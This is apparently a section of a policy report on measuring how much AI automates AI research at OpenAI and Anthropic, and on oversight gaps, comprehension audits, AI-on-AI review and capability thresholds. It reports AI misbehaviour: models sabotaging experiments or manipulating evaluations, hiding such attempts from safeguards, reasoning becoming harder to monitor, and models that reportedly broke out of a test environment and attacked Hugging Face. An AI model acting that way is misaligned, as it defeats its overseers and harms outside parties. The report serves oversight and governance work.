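OpenAI has published more about individual tasks. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, so meeting it doesn't show whether the system completes multi-day tasks routinely or only in exceptional cases.

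People were still doing much of the work. Help Net Security reports that on tasks of four to eight hours, people had to intervene in over half of the cases where OpenAI's agents succeeded. That percentage excludes the tasks the agents failed. If, for example, agents succeeded on 40 of 100 such tasks and needed help with 22 of those, they would have completed only 18 of the 100 alone.

This also makes OpenAI's figures hard to compare with Anthropic's. If an agent completes most of a task but a researcher corrects its course halfway through, OpenAI counts the task as one with human intervention. Anthropic could still classify such a task as led by Claude, because level 4 of its scale explicitly allows a person to correct the AI's course.

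Ramez Naam, who earlier compared METR's time horizons with the laboratories' own data, reads OpenAI's chart of results on real research tasks as flat. But a different OpenAI chart, which Help Net Security reproduces, shows every category of research activity increasing since the start of the year. Both could be right, because if agents improve and researchers respond by giving them harder problems, the success rate can stay level while the agents do more useful work. Sorting tasks by their expected length only partly corrects for this, because one four-hour task can be much harder than another.

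But Naam's reading has some merit. A company can increase agent activity by running more agents, while a rising success rate on tasks of constant difficulty would show that the agents had become more capable. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly cautions that OpenAI's measure of agent workdays shows how much work the company is handing over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

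### Shares of different things

The most widely quoted figures are for code. Chan and colleagues cite a claim by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Bodkin and colleagues report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all now put their shares at 75% or more. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase.

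Google's figure covers the whole company, including code unrelated to AI research, while Anthropic's covers only code that it kept. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do. A person could specify every function and check every line and still have AI write 80% of the code. That is why Claude could write more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May but lead only 26% of the company's research work three months later.

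None of the main measures is a share of the same thing:

| Measure | Share of what |
|---|---|
| Google: 50% written by AI | New code across the company |
| Anthropic: over 80% written by Claude | Code merged in May 2026 |
| Anthropic: 26% led by Claude | AI R&D work in August 2026, as graded from internal records |
| OpenAI: over half with human intervention | Successful agent tasks of four to eight hours |
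| Anthropic: about 6% for safety | Compute for all AI R&D in one July week |
| Anthropic: about 12% for safety | Compute for AI-driven R&D in the same week |
| Proposed time metric | Working time of human researchers |
| Proposed capital share | Total R&D spending |

Nobody can average these figures or use them to rank the companies. Even two figures with the same name might measure different things, because one company could count a task as finished when the agent stops and another only when a reviewer approves the result.

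### What a share of the work means for speed

It's tempting to assume that a laboratory in which AI writes 80% of the code must be moving several times faster. To see why that doesn't follow, let p be the fraction of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take people, and let s be how many times faster AI does that part. If the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

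S = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 30% of research time, and AI does 80% of the coding ten times faster than people would. Then AI's share of the work, p, is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The research now takes 0.76 + 0.024 = 0.784 of the original time, so it goes only about 1.28 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up would be no more than 1.32 times. To double the laboratory's pace with AI still working ten times faster (s = 10), AI would have to take over about 56% of all the work.

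Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has encountered a textbook case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude generated more code. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that review can take longer than it used to. If checking all the new code added 10% of the original research time, the speed-up in the example would fall from 1.28 to about 1.13.

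By the same reasoning, the headline figure in Anthropic's index, the 26% of work led by Claude, may not describe the most important part of the change. Another 64% of the work is collaborative. If AI made the Claude-led work ten times faster and the collaborative work twice as fast, speeds chosen purely for illustration, the overall speed-up would be about 2.2. Collaboration would save 32% of the original time, compared with about 23% for the work that Claude leads. This calculation assumes that the index weights work by the time it used to take people. With a different weighting, the percentages could not be converted into a speed-up in this way.

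A record of researchers' time would help here if a company starts it early enough. In the coding example, people and AI together now spend 0.084 of the original time on code, which is only 11% of the shorter total. Someone who began measuring now would conclude that coding had always been a minor part of research and underestimate what automating it had achieved.

A small increase in the share of research that AI does speeds up the work much more when that share is already high. If AI works a hundred times faster than people, raising its share from 20% to 29% increases the speed-up from about 1.25 times to 1.4 times. Raising it from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from about 9 times to 50 times, at least until the laboratory runs short of chips. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that a single human task, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back an otherwise automated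 laboratory. Automating that task might hardly change the metrics but greatly accelerate progress.

### Secrecy and gaming

Without common reporting, outsiders have to use blog posts and earnings calls to work out how much of a laboratory's research AI does. In October 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released their figures, Sarma and colleagues published a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement, but found no systematic reporting on how much of it takes place. The public can't see, for example, what share of research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic's plan to publish its metrics regularly is a start, but one company using its own method isn't a reporting system.

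Companies have good reason to keep a detailed breakdown of their compute secret, since it would show competitors how large their resources are and which research they are prioritizing. According to Chan and colleagues, in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing the compute used for their main training runs, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Publishing only industry-wide totals would protect companies if enough of them took part. With only two, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's.

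Companies also have incentives to overstate or understate the figures. A high share of AI-led work advertises the product to customers and investors. It may also invite regulation, and Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. The political context can also change quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company described its progress while its chief scientist was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. If a law imposed burdensome duties at a 30% share, a company at 26% would have a strong incentive not to count borderline tasks as AI-led.

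Most of the metrics would be easy to manipulate without lying. A company could raise AI's share of its code by letting agents write long-winded programs, or lower its count of AI-led tasks by having a person approve more intermediate steps without checking them closely. Staff surveys are unreliable even when staff answer honestly. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected to Anthropic's use of survey evidence in a risk report, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

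Several metrics are harder to game than one. If a company reports that AI leads twice as much of its research as last year, its internal inference should normally have grown, and its researchers should be spending more of their time instructing AI and reviewing its work. If neither has happened, somebody should ask why. Spending records are especially useful for this kind of cross-check because a company also needs them for its accounts and tax returns, and can't easily keep a different version for AI policy.

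### What an outside check would require

To check Anthropic's index, evaluators would need to draw their own sample from the complete work records. They would also need to look for work missing from those records, for example by picking jobs at random from the logs of the company's computing clusters and seeing whether each one appears in the material the index uses.

People should then regrade part of the sample without seeing the models' grades or the dates of the work. The dates are hidden because a grader who expects AI's share to have risen may give AI more credit for work from August than for work from February. With a simple random sample of 400 equally weighted tasks, the margin of error from chance alone would be about four percentage points either side of 26%. Reducing it to two points would take around 1,850 tasks, which is a lot of expert reading but reasonable for an important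 public statistic.

A larger sample wouldn't correct a biased grader. Suppose the models correctly classify 90% of the work that Claude leads but also put 10% of all other work in that category. If the true share were 20%, the measured share would be exactly 26%, with 18 points from correct grades and 8 from mistakes. The February result of less than 1% is somewhat reassuring, because the rate of such mistakes must have been much lower than 10% that month. It might still have risen by August, when more work was close to the boundary between collaborating and leading.

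Anthropic would also have to keep the grader constant. If a newer model grades each edition of the index, some of any change may come from the grader rather than the research. To separate the two, the company could regrade a fixed set of old records with every new model and publish the difference. For the same reason, it should fix the weights in advance and, when it adds tasks to the list, calculate the index with and without them for a while.

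Such a check requires access to some of the company's most sensitive material, since its work records contain its research ideas. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic says it will give embedded evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with them by November. The evaluators could do the grading on the company's premises and publish only the percentages, the margin of error and how often human graders disagreed with the models, none of which would help a competitor build a better model.

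## Checking whether people still understand and control the research

Oversight, as Chan and colleagues use the term, requires both understanding and informed control. A manager who signs off on a training run without understanding it isn't overseeing it, and neither is a researcher who spots a flawed experiment but has no power to stop it. Even an independently checked figure for AI's share of the research therefore wouldn't show whether people still oversaw the work.

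"Oversight demand" is how much oversight the research needs. "Oversight capacity" is how much a laboratory could provide, given its staff's expertise, time and monitoring tools. The "oversight gap" is the difference between demand and the oversight people actually carry out. A laboratory with plenty of capacity can therefore still have a large gap if it skips checks to save time. Chan and colleagues look at whether demand is rising or falling. They don't try to define how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for it.

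Automation can widen or narrow the gap. When agents write the code, researchers have more time to review it. Agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them constantly, which human staff would not accept. But agents produce far more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. If progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, because the next model could be a bigger advance than the one before it.

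### How review falls behind

Suppose a laboratory's agents make 1,000 code changes a week, and each takes 12 minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all takes 200 hours a week, which is exactly the time reviewers have at first. Every six months, the number of changes then doubles, while the laboratory increases the available review hours by 10%.

| Months | Changes per week | Review hours needed | Review hours available | Share reviewed properly | Minutes per change if people review all of them |
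|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 100% | 12 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 400 | 220 | 55% | 6.6 |
| 12 | 4,000 | 800 | 242 | 30% | 3.6 |
| 18 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 266 | 17% | 2 |

In this example, the gap grows to more than 1,300 hours a week even though reviewers are as careful as before and work a third more hours than they did at the start. The company can either review one change in six properly or spend two minutes on every change. The second option looks better in the company's statistics because 100% of the changes still count as reviewed.

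OpenAI's research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of a human researcher, according to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*. If checking one agent-workday took two hours, each researcher would spend more than six hours of an eight-hour day on review.

Public code shows a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. People still reviewed about 80% of accepted changes that showed no trace of AI use, much as before. However, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traceable AI use. Multiplying the figures suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly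 more, on nearly three times as much code. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different groups of contributors.

AI may not be the whole explanation. Comments declined almost as much for changes with no detected AI use, although some of those probably involved undetected AI. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely. Public projects may not resemble a frontier laboratory, where staff work on secret code and have different reasons to review it.

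A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, tested understanding directly. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. This is better evidence that AI use can weaken understanding, but the experiment studied people learning something new, not experts supervising work in their own field.

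### Measuring the gap

The most direct of Chan and colleagues' measures is the defect rate in AI-generated work at each level of review. A company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and logs of how agents monitored training runs. For each item, it would record the type of human review, how much AI helped the reviewer, and any defects, including how serious they were and when someone found them. If defects became more common at the same level of review, the research would need more oversight.

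Levels of review are hard to compare because reviewers spend longer on risky changes, so closely reviewed work could have more defects than work that nobody checked. Assigning some reviews at random would solve this. Recent work will also seem to have fewer defects than old work because people have had less time to find them. Existing tests may also be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

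A permission list gives an earlier warning than a defect rate, which only shows problems after they occur. Before agents can change production code, start a training run, deploy a model or open sensitive data, the company has to decide how much human approval they need. But managers may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them, so an auditor would need to compare the list with the logs.

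The survey of high-stakes decisions can include a question about how people oversaw the AI's contribution. However, researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the survey doesn't measure whether the decision was good.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies record each subversion incident, such as a sabotaged experiment or a manipulated evaluation. Each record would include the model, the task, how much autonomy the model had, how staff caught the attempt, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A rising count could mean either that models are behaving worse or that companies are getting better at detecting incidents.

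Staged sabotage tests in a sealed copy of the company's systems would help to estimate how many real sabotage attempts its safeguards miss. If the safeguards catch 60% of staged attempts and the company has logged 12 real ones, the true number might be about 20. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones. If the model is trying to hide its attempts, the true number would probably be higher.

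### Comprehension audits

None of these measures tests what researchers understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which resembles a thesis defence. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

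The unit of audit is a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a finished experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the training method. A single contribution could include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

Auditors need expert technical knowledge of the field and long-term access to the company's code and documents. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting of about ninety minutes at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The company chooses who attends, but the auditors can insist on anyone who played a material part in the work. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions.

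At least one person in the room must be able to adequately answer every question about design, implementation and the research process. For findings and the analysis of results, the standard is good familiarity and evidence of careful thought. Nobody has to explain the trained model's internal workings beyond what the industry generally understands. The auditors don't calculate a numerical score.

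| Result | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Contributors show adequate understanding of everything the auditors examine | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | Understanding falls short in a non-critical area, or a key person has recently left | A manager must fix the problem by a deadline |
| Failure | Contributors have one critical gap, or generally poor understanding of an important part | The company pauses releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team shows that it understands |
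| Unable to assess | The meeting doesn't take place in time | The same pause until it does |

After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. Individuals would face no penalty, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

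Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built software that runs experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes any run that stops early. In fact, it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails. Colleagues had reviewed every code change at normal speed. The auditors were led to this team because its output had tripled while comments per line fell.

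In the second case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and reports the second result. The engineer can't justify discarding the first result and never entered the problem in the bug tracker, but knows exactly what was done and what remains unexplained. The auditors recommend better practice and give a pass. This keeps the audit focused on understanding, but it also lets a team pass with unsound research.

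### How many audits, and what they could miss

If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, the company would need 90 audits, which would take about 45 weeks at the two per week that Bodkin and colleagues plan for a pilot. When failures are rare, auditors would therefore have to target suspicious work, while still choosing some at random to track the failure rate over time. Even if all 17 audits were passes, the true failure rate could be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level.

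No laboratory has tried the method, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. They propose a pilot in which two full-time auditors would carry out 22 audits over three months. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and about 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting setting up access. One condition for success is that the two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time.

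If the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. A simple control would be to question a few researchers about contributions they had no part in. If they also passed, the audit would be too easy.

The audits would take little of the laboratory's time, so the bigger obstacle is making them independent. Few organisations have the expertise to do them, and there are few laboratories to hire those that do. Most of these auditors also depend on the laboratories for voluntary access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer the law to require audits and not let the company choose its auditor. They acknowledge that a secret project could escape the audits, although one that used a lot of compute would be hard to hide.

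The exemption for the model's internal workings is reasonable, because no team could pass without it. But a team might understand every line of its training code and still be unable to predict what the resulting model will do. The exemption also depends on what the industry currently understands, so the standard could drop if AI-led research left the whole industry understanding less.

### When a person must look immediately

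An audit takes place weeks or months after the work, but OpenAI wants an international standard to address which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026). The company fears that people could end up unable to oversee "research processes they no longer understand", as quoted in Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*. Several measures that Chan and colleagues and Bodkin and colleagues designed for other purposes could serve as triggers.

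| Candidate trigger | Related measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is about to start a large training run, deploy a model or open sensitive data | Permission list | Approval can become a formality |
| Staff are about to adopt an AI recommendation on a major decision largely unchanged | Survey of high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate AI's part |
| An agent appears to sabotage an experiment or manipulate a result | Subversion incidents | It may have misunderstood its instructions |
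| A serious defect turns up in work already in use | Defect rate | The harm may already have happened |
| A team's output rises sharply while review comments per line fall | Auditors' warning signs | Steady figures don't prove understanding |
| The last person who understood a component leaves | Comprehension audit | The company has to know who understands what |

The first is the strongest candidate because it applies before anything has gone wrong and doesn't depend on detecting misbehaviour. A falling comment rate develops over months, so it is a better reason for an audit than for an urgent review. When staff leave, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving those who remain about two months to regain an understanding of an important system if they want to keep building on it.

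A standard would also have to limit the number of alerts. If one in a hundred of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents triggered a one-hour review each day, the reviews would occupy about 38 people full time. The standard should also specify whether an agent stops while it waits for review, because an agent that continues could do much more work before the review is finished.

### Using AI to oversee AI

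One way to address a shortage of reviewers is to have AI do some of the reviewing. AI can read every log without tiring and may eventually catch more errors than people do. Some of this is already happening. Bodkin and colleagues cite an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote that staff had little choice but to have one copy of Astra read another's output.

In the earlier example, a tool that made reviewers three times as fast would let them check half of the changes after 18 months instead of a sixth. But at those growth rates, a one-off gain of that size delays the decline in the share they can check by only about eleven months. For reviewers to keep up permanently, the tool would have to keep improving as fast as the agents' output grew.

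People would also have to check the tool. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain serious defects, and an AI reviewer flags 40 of them and nothing else. Ten defects remain among the 960 changes it passed. If people recheck a tenth of those changes, they will find one defect on average, but about a third of the time they will find none and may conclude that the tool is perfect. Planting known defects measures what the tool misses more efficiently, but if the reviewer is built on the same model as the AI that wrote the changes, both may overlook kinds of defects that the planted ones don't include.

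Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an addition to human understanding, but not as a substitute until somebody shows that it is adequate. They know of no documented case in which a frontier laboratory's real work uses the research protocols for supervising more capable systems. AI also increasingly writes the software that monitors and restricts agents, and somebody has to understand that software too. A comprehension audit could cover it like any other contribution, so the two approaches are more compatible than they first appear.

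In November, OpenAI proposed that the first industry-wide limit on more powerful systems should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Much of this monitoring depends on reading a model's reasoning, which became less reliable with GPT-6.2 Astra in some of OpenAI's tests.

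## Thresholds at which a developer must act

A capability threshold commits a developer to a specific response when an indicator, such as the pace of AI progress, reaches a set level, such as twice the normal pace. The figures described so far carry no such duty, so a laboratory could report all of them and carry on as before. A threshold also requires someone to decide whether the indicator has reached the set level.

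Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company runs automated tests before each major release and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results, can ask for deeper tests, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The decision rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not on test scores alone.

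Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for AI research

OpenAI set its thresholds for AI research in April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework containing them was still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

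| Threshold | Indicator | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Effect on researchers' work | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | Ability of an AI agent | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
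| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Time needed for a generational improvement | One fifth of the time in 2024, sustainably for several months | The same halt |
| Anthropic, substitution | Ability to replace research staff | All research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger testing of safeguards, and externally reviewed risk reports |
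| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of progress in overall AI capabilities | Double the pace without significant AI contributions, with automation plausibly a substantial cause | The same measures |

OpenAI promises the more drastic response, but at a much higher threshold. Its example of the lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, or five times the 2024 pace, sustained for "several months". If that means three months, the laboratory would make as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace before it met the indicator. A laboratory that ran indefinitely at four times the 2024 pace would never meet it.

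The leading indicator should give earlier warning, but OpenAI does not define a superhuman research scientist. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that models already outperform people at some narrow tasks, so OpenAI needs to explain what more a model would have to do to qualify. The critique also points out that the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety document published with the model, listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance on tests, but none for self-improvement.

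The High level is vague in a different way. OpenAI's automated research intern sounds like the assistant in the definition, but the company claimed that the intern could do some multi-day tasks, while the threshold measures its effect on every researcher. To apply the threshold, OpenAI would have to estimate how much an imaginary human assistant would have helped each researcher in 2024.

Anthropic's acceleration test defines a doubled pace as making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that "effective compute" grows 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a company that doubled the pace would achieve 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold.

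Doubling researchers' productivity falls well short of the threshold. If compute still triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold instead of 3-fold for a combined 81-fold increase, three times the usual pace. In the simple growth model described earlier, with λ = 0.6, tripling the pace takes about 6.2 times as much research effort. Staff could therefore truthfully report a fourfold gain in their own output while the company remained below the threshold.

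Anthropic arrived at this wording in stages. Until February 2026, it had a separate, lower threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, whose only threshold for AI research was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity, so after readers noted that the wording could be clearer, Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1 in April. The July text lets the company act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

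With the entry-level threshold gone, the current one gives little warning before progress is already very fast. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible. It did keep part of the old response, as it must now report regularly on the risk that its models could sabotage its work.

### Applying the twofold test

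thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This lower bound is below a doubling but doesn't rule one out. METR's tests of Opus 5.5 could show only what that one model can do. To measure the pace of progress, an evaluator needs scores for a series of the company's models, including unreleased ones.

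The series of models in METR's November study included three internal ones that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so a doubling was still neither established nor ruled out.

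METR, an outside evaluator, was readier than Anthropic to conclude that the company had crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, went further and wrote that "it looks like" Anthropic had crossed the dramatic-acceleration threshold.

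Anthropic's position changed within days. It had told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, then stated that the company did not consider that model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic filed a second amendment announcing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

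Zinner argues that both documents could be right, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. The July policy supports looking at the research as a whole for the acceleration test, which concerns the pace of progress and doesn't require any particular model to have caused it. A company that checks its models one at a time could find each one below the threshold even though its pace of progress had doubled.

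Basing the decision on expectations allows a company to act early, but outsiders cannot check a forecast about unreleased models without seeing the data behind it. The public would have had little basis for objecting if Anthropic had announced the same thing some months earlier or later.

### How long a doubled pace stays hidden

Even a company with full access to its own data needs time to notice that the pace of its AI progress has doubled. Suppose its models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and the pace suddenly rises to 30. The company takes one reading at the moment of the change and another t months later. Assume each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, and that the company knows its normal pace exactly.

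The models now gain an extra 1.25 points a month. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 points, so the extra progress amounts to two standard deviations when

1.25 × t = 2 × 1.41

which gives t ≈ 2.3 months. If the error at each reading were two points, it would take 4.5 months.

These figures are optimistic. Random error could hide some of the gain, so at 2.3 months the company has only an even chance of seeing a difference that large. For an 84% chance, it would have to wait about 3.4 months. In practice, the normal pace is also uncertain, and progress is more likely to speed up gradually than overnight.

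Showing that progress is faster than normal is also much easier than showing that it has doubled. After 2.3 months, a typical estimate in this example would be 2 times the normal pace, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 3. Narrowing the interval to between 1.8 and 2.2 would take more than eleven months if the company still relied on only two readings. More frequent readings would help only if their errors were independent, and a flaw in the index would affect every reading.

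Anthropic told investors that it had not always recognised significant accelerations immediately and might fail to recognise one in time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. A warning threshold should therefore sit below the level at which the danger begins by at least as much progress as the company could make before noticing, which is nearly six index points in the example.

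### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, whether a company has to act depends on whether it must show that it has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't. In the example above, a company whose progress had stayed normal would also need about 2.3 months of data to rule out a doubling. If the company has to act only once a doubling is proven, it can delay the response by measuring badly. Requiring it to act whenever it can't rule out a doubling gives it good reason to measure often and well, because poor measurement would then trigger the response.

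OpenAI has used the more cautious rule for cyberattacks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating some models as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because the company could not rule this out. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level.

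Outsiders had questioned that lower rating weeks earlier, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). The same article raised the possibility that the threshold might require a more severe kind of attack, such as one that gives deep control over an operating system. OpenAI's definition refers to working attacks "of all severity levels" on "many" well-protected critical systems, so a single spectacular attack could leave it unclear whether the threshold had been reached.

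The thresholds for AI research are at least as open to dispute. The interval METR found at Anthropic would have triggered a rule that required action whenever a doubling was possible, but not one that required proof of a doubling. Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes or expects a doubling and it is at least plausible that automation caused much of it. The lower standard for causation is sensible, because working out the causes takes even longer than measuring the pace.

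### Anthropic's revised pause commitment

Until February 2026, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did.

Version 3.0 ended that by separating what Anthropic plans to do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

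Under version 3.1, the company can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Some of its commitments apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. Whether to stop, which the old policy specified in its text, now depends much more on the company's judgment at the time.

GovAI concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. It did not endorse Anthropic's change to its framework outright, and thought that whether the change did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. Other companies' reactions matter because GovAI also describes these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. If companies and lawmakers copied the first version, they may copy the weaker one too.

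The collective action argument is strongest where a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead. It is a weaker reason to drop the commitment in advance, because a company could keep a firm promise with an exception for that case. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This exception is harder to use than Anthropic's general reservation, but OpenAI still decides whether the conditions are met.

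Anthropic slowed down in some ways after announcing that it had met its acceleration threshold. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before new frontier models could help improve later ones. Amodei described the training delay as a proactive step that no safety incident had prompted.

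This is some evidence that a company can hold back without a binding promise. But Amodei himself recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one his company adopted. A company can make a voluntary measure as short as it likes, and the policy gives outsiders no grounds to demand a longer one.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic has largely replaced its fixed lists of safeguards with recommendations that developers make arguments of this kind. For AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that neither outsiders, including those backed by major states, nor insiders, even the chief executive, will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using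 or stealing the model. It also recommends a strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, whether because of dangerous goals they acquired in training or for another reason.

The third point is the hardest to support because AI systems may have produced much of the evidence. Anthropic recommends that the argument consider whether a model could have manipulated the data, which would require some evidence collected and checked independently by people. A safety case that relied on an AI reviewer finding no problems would need a separate argument for trusting the reviewer.

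In September, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before further large training runs. A safety case made only before public release comes too late if the model has already spent months working on its successor inside the company. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connected the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra with the need for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

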